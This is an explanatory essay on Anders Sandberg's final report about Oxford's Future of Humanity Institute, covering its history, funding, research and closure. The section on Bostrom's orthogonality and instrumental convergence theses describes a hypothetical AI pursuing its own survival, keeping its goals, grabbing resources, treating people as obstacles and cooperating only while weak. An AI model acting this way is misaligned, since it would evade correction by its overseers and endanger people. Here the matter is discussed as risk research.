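# Anders Sandberg's Final Report on the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024

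## The report and the history it tells

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the disasters that might end them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty), which managed its hiring and finances, though FHI also employed mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers. It helped start the academic study of human extinction, and it worked on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence well before most universities took an interest.

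In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's account of what the group had done, what he thought it had learned and what it would take to build another. Of the report's 92 pages, about twelve cover the history and more than thirty summarise the research. Short chapters on concepts, publicity and lessons follow, and the last twenty-five pages are nearly all photographs. Sandberg calls the document an epitaph. He warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete", and that although colleagues contributed, the perspective is his own. The Future of Humanity Institute (2024) deposited it in Oxford's research archive on 12 April, four days before the institute closed, but Sandberg describes the closure in the past tense.

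Sandberg worked at FHI for nearly all of its history and stayed to the end. In a blog post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he recalls interviewing for the job in July 2005 and moving to Oxford in January 2006. He was also close to the director, a fellow Swede. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), found that the two had belonged to the same online community of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities) and had lodged in the same Oxford house. The report is therefore good evidence on dates, people and sums of money, and other documents confirm much of this. It is weaker on the quarrel with the Faculty because Sandberg does not give the Faculty's side. Ough's article is the closest to an independent history, but it also relies on former FHI staff because the Faculty's chair declined an interview.

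### The ideas FHI worked with

Existential risk was central to the institute's work. Sandberg defines it as the ways humanity can fail, by going extinct too early or by losing its long-term potential. A collapse from which civilization never recovered would count under the second part of that definition, even if millions of people lived through it. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for worldwide disasters, including those that people could recover from.

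Longtermism is one reason to prioritize such risks. If people's welfare counts equally whenever they live, then it matters a great deal how our decisions affect people in the far future, who may vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Longtermists conclude that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On this view, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, though those deaths alone are reason enough to fear it.

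Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher who became one of FHI's senior researchers, was among its founders. Ough recounts that the movement began by focusing on poverty in the developing world and later embraced longtermism. Effective altruists got their interest in existential risk from FHI, and Sandberg writes that FHI learned from them to choose topics by asking where its work would add the most to what others would do anyway.

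The last two terms concern artificial intelligence. AI safety is research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend without causing serious harm. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* described it as a matter of computer science techniques. AI governance is the study of the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described the problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" so that advanced AI is beneficial. Sandberg explains that FHI came to treat the two as separate jobs because a technical method for building safe AI would not by itself make anyone use it.

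### A three-year project

FHI's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. According to Ough, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom had heard through the philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and made his case to the university's development office. A small share of the gift, which reached FHI through what is now the Oxford Martin School, covered a few salaries for three years. Sandberg finds it surprising that the institute started at all. Academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these.

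AI was a minor topic when the Future of Humanity Institute began. Bostrom listed four research programmes on the institute's first web page. Two dealt with human enhancement, the use of science and technology to improve people's minds, bodies and lifespans. A third covered global catastrophic risks. AI appeared only in the fourth, on future technologies, along with molecular manufacturing.

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI, which had three salaried researchers besides the director, worked on the part about improving cognition with its neighbour, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Sandberg writes that the staff produced the "deliverables" the grant required and used the security it gave them to pursue the questions they cared about. They also felt bound to write papers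 that ordinary academics would recognise, and to hire people whom outside members of appointment panels would accept. Some of the work was done mainly for the funding. FHI reported 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have met the terms of grants more than the aims of the institute.

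Two meetings from these years had longer-lasting effects. On 26 and 27 May 2007 FHI hosted a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying the functional structure of a brain into software. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussion into a technical roadmap the following year. From 17 to 20 July 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, which Sandberg regards as a milestone in forming an academic community around the subject. In an informal survey, the organisers asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. AI was one topic among several, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent machines. An edited book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, came out the same year.

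FHI also helped found a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in November 2006. It later became the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate, and the online forum LessWrong grew out of it.

### The turn to AI

By 2010 FHI was winding down its enhancement work. Academic and public interest remained high, but FHI's researchers had come to think the field would matter far less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. The larger push toward AI came from a book on existential risk that Bostrom began writing in 2009. Its chapter on AI kept growing and became a long research project of its own, and a study group at FHI read the drafts and wrote papers alongside them.

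In January 2011 FHI held the first Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI. Attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book, and Demis Hassabis spoke on behalf of DeepMind, the AI company he had recently co-founded. A second conference, in December 2012, ran alongside an existing academic meeting on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Between the two conferences, FHI made its first technical AI safety hires, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Sandberg writes that FHI staff later published papers at AI conferences both out of real interest and to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety contained any science.

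Funders still drew some of the staff into other work. From 2012 to 2014 the Martin School paid for a programme on the impacts of future technology. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne worked in this programme when they produced their estimate that 47 percent of jobs may be at risk from automation, which Sandberg describes as widely cited and widely misunderstood. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study the risk created when insurers share a few imperfect models of catastrophe, since an error in one model could strike many companies at once. The collaboration produced a scoring system for this risk in 2015. Sandberg judges it useful but only indirectly linked to FHI's interests, and another Oxford institute later took over the work.

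Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller. In 2015 FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. The European Research Council also awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* reported growth of one third within the year.

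### What the money allowed

Sandberg lists the earlier funding in a footnote. The table shows those sums alongside the two later grants from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Private donor, supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £0.225m |
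| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Other private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76m |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy, package of awards | 2018 | up to £13.3m |

Sandberg attributes 60 percent of the 2005–2016 income to the Martin School, 20 percent to Amlin and 20 percent to private donors. The first five rows match this split and add up to just under £4.4 million. The two Open Philanthropy grants total £14.9 million, about 3.4 times as much.

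That ratio needs two corrections. First, the footnote omits the European grants and the money from the Future of Life Institute, so FHI's real income before 2017 was higher. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), a write-up of the first grant, states that academic grants made up the bulk of FHI's funding, which is hard to reconcile with Sandberg's percentages. Second, £13.3 million was the maximum. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million up front and reserved the rest for recruiting staff. Counting only the up-front part, the two grants still came to about 1.7 times everything in the footnote. The £13.3 million donation was the largest in the Faculty's history, and Sandberg reports that a large part of it remained unspent because FHI could not hire.

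The 2017 grant is the clearest example of why unrestricted money mattered. FHI was then spending about £1 million a year and had £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, to which Open Philanthropy's grant added £1 million. FHI could now hire without waiting for the result of a grant application, and could keep researchers on between one project's funding and the next. It could also choose its own subjects, whereas it had earlier studied insurance models partly because an insurer was paying.

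Sandberg describes the new funding as "generous and unrestricted", which fits the first grant better than the second. Open Philanthropy assigned the largest parts of the 2018 package to a training programme, biosecurity and AI governance, and made some of the money conditional on successful hiring. These terms may not have felt restrictive, because the funder and the institute wanted much the same things. But FHI's structure in its best years, with a big training programme and two policy-minded teams, closely matched what Open Philanthropy had agreed to pay for.

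The funder's staff also had doubts in 2017. They thought that FHI's junior researchers worked without much guidance from a senior figure, and that Bostrom, whose salary other money already covered, did a substantial fraction of the most valuable work. Additional funding might therefore have diminishing returns.

### The peak years

FHI gave its new teams wide autonomy. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which grew into the largest of them. The Future of Life Institute traces the program to a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center that Bostrom had begun in 2015. In August 2018, Dafoe published *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field. GovAI reported that by the end of that year the group had five full-time researchers and a new name, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

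GovAI left Oxford in 2021, and Sandberg and the group explain the move differently. Sandberg writes that it left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Faculty's administration. In *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, a post from the time of the move, GovAI's staff first cited a job offer. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, but the university would not let him hold both posts, and the group's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. The staff added that a nonprofit would have much lower administrative overhead and that most of their members already worked outside Oxford. Several of them still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation, so they had reason to be tactful. Even so, Sandberg omits the job offer that prompted the move, and GovAI attributes the rule that forced the choice to the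 university, without mentioning the Faculty.

The biosecurity team worked on natural and engineered pathogens. An earlier Open Philanthropy grant had paid for one of its key hires, Piers Millett. In December 2017, FHI staff attended the United Nations meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva.

The Research Scholars Programme answered a difficulty in recruiting. FHI's job advertisements drew plenty of applicants, but Sandberg and his colleagues often found them too narrow and too little interested in connecting their work with other people's. From 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt ran a scheme that put promising people on two-year salaried contracts and left most of their time free. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page sets out the rest:

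- Scholars could take up to four six-week projects a year, each under a supervisor.
- In the second year they chose a larger project lasting three to six months.
- A personal advisor met each scholar every fortnight.
- Applicants needed no significant research record, and their projects did not have to be research at all, so long as they chose them by thinking about long-term consequences first.

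Eight of the first ten scholars to leave made their plans public in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*. Three of the eight took or kept posts at FHI. Another went to a Washington think tank that studies emerging technology, and one received $200,000 to run a new research institute. The programme thus helped recruit people as well as train them. Open Philanthropy later added £1.3 million to hire more scholars.

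The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight scholarships from the 2019–20 academic year to doctoral students in fields from computer science to international relations. The scholarships included full funding and a desk at FHI. Summer fellows came for shorter stays, and FHI ran the first Summer Research Fellowship of its own in 2020.

By the time the pandemic began, the institute had grown from four staff to around 40, plus interns and visitors. Sandberg remembers desks in every conceivable space and standing-room-only research meetings. Most staff had contracts of two or three years, because Oxford made dismissal almost impossible, and FHI offered extensions to perhaps 30 percent of those it hired. This turnover meant that the institute would shrink quickly if it stopped hiring. In his blog post, Sandberg admits that the short contracts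 were bad for careers and "really bit us once we could not hire".

### The pandemic and Trajan House

In early 2020 the biosecurity team noticed reports of a new coronavirus and advised colleagues to prepare to work from home. Ord launched *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk for general readers, on 6 March, two weeks before lockdown. FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting project, which combined epidemic models with human forecasts and advised several governments. Sandberg says it reached 10,000 users a day. Research scholars also worked on a study of 41 countries that estimated how much measures other than drugs and vaccines had slowed the spread of the virus.

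In 2020 the Faculty began a freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising. During the pandemic, FHI moved from Littlegate House, its cramped home since the early years, to Trajan House, a converted school building that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and several like-minded organisations. The planners had laid out the lunch room so that people from the groups would mix. University regulations barred FHI's staff from the nap room, and the large whiteboards on which they had worked out ideas together stayed at Littlegate House. Tanya Singh, who had held several of the senior operations posts, left in June 2022. By then the headcount had fallen back to what it was when she arrived in 2017.

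## What the report says FHI found out about existential risk and AI

Sandberg describes much of FHI's research as exploratory. Staff checked whether progress on a neglected question was possible, produced a first result to show that it was, and then tried to interest others. Many of these results rest on rough arithmetic, but even very inaccurate estimates can rank two dangers correctly if one is thousands of times larger than the other.

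### The natural risk of extinction

Sandberg writes that most existential risk appears to come from people rather than nature. His best evidence comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which estimates how high the yearly risk from nature could be. A list of known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, might leave out something nobody has thought of, so the estimate is based on the fact that humans have survived every hazard so far, known or unknown.

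"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" uses the length of time humans have survived to limit μ, the yearly chance that nature wipes us out. If μ is constant, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia put the age of anatomically modern humans at about 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, our chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly lower. It also gives a tighter limit of 1 in 87,000 with modest confidence, since at that rate we would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers that limit to 1 in 870,000. This last figure is the least certain, because several species of *Homo* died out while the genus survived. Over a century, the three limits correspond to extinction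 risks of roughly 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 percent.

This calculation can mislead because only survivors can do it. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that dates its own fossils will find that it has existed for at least that long, however dangerous its world. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and Bostrom had worked on such effects before he founded FHI.

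To estimate the size of the bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the delay between the first humans and the first humans able to study their own past. The bias is small in their simplest model, where the crucial step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few lineages that reached science would have to reach it quickly, so they would look back on a short history rather than a long one like ours.

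The argument fails if science always takes a fixed time to arrive, because every scientific species would then have a long history, and ours would not be evidence about the risk of natural extinction. The paper argues that a fixed time is implausible. If natural disasters killed off species like ours every 10,000 years on average, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be one in 200 million according to the paper, though its formula gives nearer one in 500 million. Anyone who accepts that we were that lucky has little reason to rule out science arriving early. The paper also points out that artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the timing was flexible.

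Other records are consistent with the limits. Typical mammal species die out at a rate of at most about two per million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions need not threaten the whole species, though by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years, almost as often as the loosest limit allows for extinctions and far more often than the tighter ones do. The most severe eruption of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

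These limits apply only to natural risks. There is much less evidence about man-made risks, and the paper acknowledges that its discussion of them is speculative. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest natural limit. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but the argument is persuasive because natural risk is so low that man-made risk does not have to be high to exceed it.

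Sandberg calls it a strong case, which seems fair for extinction. But he extends the conclusion to existential risk in general, which includes permanent losses that people survive, and the paper did not measure those. Its upper limits on risk also apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so they do not cover a natural disease that air travel helps to spread.

### The unilateralist's curse

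If people are the main danger, it matters how they come to do harm. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes one way that well-meaning and careful people can cause harm.

In a hypothetical case, five laboratories have each discovered how to make a dangerous virus. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has an independent 10 percent chance of judging otherwise and publishing it. Only one needs to publish for the method to become public. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41 percent. With twenty laboratories, it would be about 88 percent. In general, if N agents each err independently with probability p, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

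The most optimistic laboratory in this example decides for everybody, even though all the laboratories are unselfish and equally good at judging. This resembles what economists call the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 when many others could have done so and had not. The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can veto a good plan.

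The authors' remedy is a "principle of conformity". People who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways of doing this:

- The agents can share their information and reasoning. This is the obvious first step, but it may be slow, and sometimes sharing the information is the very act in dispute.
- Each agent can discount their own judgment. They assume that they are the most optimistic member of the group, and ask what the act would be worth if that were so. In the authors' simple model, an agent in a group of four should act only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error.
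- Agents can defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote even when they privately disagree. The authors' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought."

A majority vote would cut the risk in the laboratory example from 41 percent to just under 1 percent, but only if the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five share a mistaken assumption, they will vote for the same mistake. In a real case of deference, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They did so at the Asilomar Conference the following year and agreed on guidelines.

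"The Unilateralist's Curse" considers the objection that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. The paper replies that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that the vote could include the wider public. It adds that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

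A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats this as a concession that the historical record does not support the principle. That overstates it, since Bostrom and colleagues wrote only that it was unclear whether universal conformity would have done good overall. But their last reply is a large concession, because it means the principle helps only where people are not already too cautious, and someone deciding whether to act alone may have no good way to tell whether they are.

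### Intelligence without good values

FHI's best-known work on AI begins with the question of what would motivate a highly intelligent machine. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents two theses against the common expectation that a machine far more intelligent than humans would also be wiser and kinder.

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

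Some philosophers would answer that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that even if they are right, a machine could lack that kind of rationality and still be extremely good at achieving its goals, which is the ability that makes it dangerous.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom discusses five:

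- staying in existence, since an agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still around;
- keeping its present goal, since a future self with another goal would stop working on this one;
- improving its own reasoning;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Even a modest goal can lead an agent to use a lot of resources. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep using more to check that it had made exactly 32, because each further check would be worth a little as long as it had nothing better to do. Bostrom qualifies this list too. For example, an agent might change its goals to win the trust of others, or leave resources alone if they were too hard to obtain.

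Together, the theses suggest that a system with a harmless-sounding goal might treat people as obstacles or raw material. It might also cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goal. Its good behaviour while it was weak would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave once it became powerful.

Readers sometimes conclude more from the theses than they establish. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. It removes the hope that intelligence brings goodness with it, but it gives no estimate of how likely developers are to build a machine with a harmful goal. That likelihood depends on how they build the machine and how well they can shape its goals. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal is easy.

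Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* presented the case for AI risk to general readers. Sandberg credits it with helping to start a worldwide conversation about the future of AI, and with providing a broader framework for thinking about technologies that could transform society.

### Services instead of an agent

Both theses concern agents, systems that choose their actions in pursuit of a goal. Drexler, a colleague at FHI, doubted that advanced AI had to take this form. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he wrote that researchers had borrowed the idea of an agent from an idealised model of human decision makers, while actual AI systems were often quite unlike minds.

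His slides for a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe the alternative. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. As it does so, AI technology improves faster and faster, and people can eventually get an AI service for any task they need, including making new services. This process doesn't require a single machine with plans of its own.

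Kaj Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Superhuman translation would count, even though it requires detailed knowledge of the world. Survival and extra resources are much less useful to a system that stops after finishing a translation than to one with an open-ended goal, so instrumental convergence is less of a worry.

The reference entry *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler calling agents "a class of service-providing products" and denying that progress needs them. He did not claim that agents were impossible or predict slow change. According to Rohin Shah's (2019) summary, automated research could produce an intelligence explosion before anyone built a single all-purpose agent.

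Drexler's argument is weakest on demand. People may want agents they could manage without, because an agent can take on a vague, long-running job with little supervision. Sandberg writes that Drexler's report anticipated many later developments, and this is partly right. AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI, and much of the industry sells AI as a service. But a few general models do most of the work that Drexler assigned to many specialised services, and by late 2026 developers were running those models as agents on jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

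### A race between developers

Even a developer who knows how to build AI safely may be tempted to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that temptation.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum M. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

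In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/M. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/M. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The gain and loss are equal when s = M/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

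When M = 1, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the lowest skill to the highest. Two teams at full enmity then choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams at full enmity, it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

The paper reports the surprising result that information can increase the risk. If the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak will take more safety risks to catch up. If every team's capability is known to all, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, although it can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own.

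The authors recommend building trust, merging teams and favouring research in which rushing gains little. They see a problem with their finding about information, because secrecy may reduce the risk in the model but also makes trust harder to build.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, depend heavily on the one about enmity, and are not evidence about real companies. A team that expects an AI disaster to kill its own members should much prefer a rival's success to a disaster, which means a low e and more caution. The model is most useful for showing that a race would be deadly only if the teams hate losing, precautions slow them down, and skill doesn't count for much.

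### Asking the experts

FHI also tried to find out when powerful AI might arrive. It published a first survey on machine intelligence in 2011. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller then surveyed several groups of experts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), posted online long after that survey, reproduces their letter to the field's 100 most cited researchers. In it, they told the researchers that the results would go into *Superintelligence*.

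The best-known survey came later. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied in May and June 2016. Grace worked at both FHI and AI Impacts, a research group that later repeated the survey. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues in the autumn of 2023.

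In both surveys, some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered a nearly identical question about every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
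| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Sandberg says the follow-up surveys showed shorter and shorter timelines. The forecasts for tasks did keep getting earlier, but they hardly moved until 2023. The forecast for occupations got later in 2022 before it got earlier.

The gap between the columns is a bigger problem. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are about 70 years apart in the 2023 survey. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point for tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Answers this sensitive to wording cannot be precise forecasts, and Sandberg also sees good reason to doubt their accuracy.

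The answers about risk may have mattered more, since they showed that people outside places like FHI were worried too. In 2016 the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. By 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of something that bad at 10 percent or more. The 2016 respondents were less convinced by the idea of an intelligence explosion, giving a median probability of 10 percent that AI would become vastly better than humans at everything within two years of matching them.

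At least one of the dated forecasts now looks too late. In 2016 the researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of writing better high-school essays than people by 2026. By 2023 chatbots such as ChatGPT could write essays that earned good grades. One early result doesn't refute a 50 percent forecast. But in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, which suggests that the pace of progress had surprised the researchers.

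### Which ideas began at FHI

Sandberg finds it striking how many concepts "originally invented at FHI" have become almost commonplace, but by his own dates some of them predate FHI's founding in 2005. He traces the concept of existential risk to a paper that Bostrom published in 2002. Differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, also dates from 2002. Astronomical waste is the argument that the future could be so large that reducing the risk of losing it matters even more than reaching it quickly. It comes from a 2003 paper that Sandberg labels "pre-FHI".

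Exploratory engineering uses known physics to work out what a technology could do before anyone can build it. Sandberg credits Drexler with pioneering the method at FHI, but elsewhere he describes Drexler as already a pioneer of it when he joined in 2011.

The unilateralist's curse first appeared in a 2012 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, which is listed in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas followed with a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, in 2013, three years before the journal version. The race model and Drexler's idea of AI services also first appeared as FHI reports. Sandberg dates Bostrom's paper on information hazards (true information that can cause harm) to 2011.

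The AI theses fall somewhere in between. Bostrom named instrumental convergence, but he credited the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with two "pioneering" papers from 2008 with the same underlying idea. In his chapter on AI, Sandberg says more carefully that FHI "formalized" discussions that people working on AI safety were already having. His statement that FHI pioneered surveys of AI experts also needs some qualification, since Grace and colleagues cite another such survey, by Seth Baum and two co-authors, from the same year as FHI's first.

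Bostrom brought several of the oldest ideas with him to FHI, so the claim is truer of FHI's people than of the institute. Sandberg also credits outsiders more than the phrase "originally invented" suggests. He writes that FHI was often not the only early actor, and that many of its outside associates did "the lion's share" of building the new fields. He says one of FHI's main roles was to give this research a stable home, where people from these fields could visit and talk.

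## Rival explanations of why the institute closed

FHI closed because of two decisions, a freeze on hiring and fundraising in 2020 and the Faculty's decision, announced in late 2023, not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter that expands his earlier article, Ough (2025) adds that FHI occasionally negotiated to have the freeze briefly eased. He also reports that Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk, told him that FHI was closing and asked for his computer back.

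Former staff agree on these events but not on the reasons for them, and the university has said very little. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it replied with the short statement it had issued when FHI closed. In that statement, the university said that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided after doing so to close the institute. It recognised FHI's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work, but gave no reason for the closure. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

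### Faculty bureaucracy

FHI itself blamed the Faculty. In its closing notice, which 404 Media quoted in *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, it complained of "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that Bostrom also spoke of a "pressure to conform".

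On this view, the Faculty's procedures suited an organisation that hardly changes, while FHI needed to move quickly into new subjects. Bostrom told Ough, in a caricature of the Faculty's approach, that it hires someone to teach ancient philosophy, and when that person retires 40 years later it hires someone else to teach ancient philosophy. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy. It also struggled to hire anyone without a conventional academic career, which he says sometimes excluded people from under-represented groups.

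Routine tasks also took a great deal of work. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the effort of reading and writing 308 emails. Getting one small grant paid into FHI's account at the Faculty had taken that many, after both the funder and the university had approved it.

The most serious example comes from the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. The offer probably came before the freeze, since the aim was to warn of a second wave, so ordinary procedure was enough to stop the project. Kulveit, who did not accuse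 anyone of obstruction, thought that the crisis had moved faster than a university can process grants, and he worried that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied.

The freeze did more damage than the paperwork, because FHI could not replace people whose contracts ran out. It still had money, with much of its largest grant unspent. In 2022 it also lost the ability to update its website. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's administration, called the decline "death by a thousand paper cuts". Bostrom recalls that she had sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end. When she left in June 2022, the Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

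Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that Oxford had designed the freeze and similar measures to throttle FHI's work. Several said relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. Bostrom remembered "more rules, dictated limitations, new procedures" in those years and wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

There is good evidence that Oxford was slow, including specific cases and similar accounts from several people. The evidence that anyone meant to destroy FHI is much weaker, because it consists mainly of what FHI's staff inferred about people who have not spoken. Sandberg himself attributes the unspent grant partly to the Faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring, which is close to the reason Bostrom says the university gave him. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg also offers an explanation that doesn't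 require malice. He compares Oxford to a coral reef full of small holes where colourful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and could not enlarge it without upsetting the neighbours.

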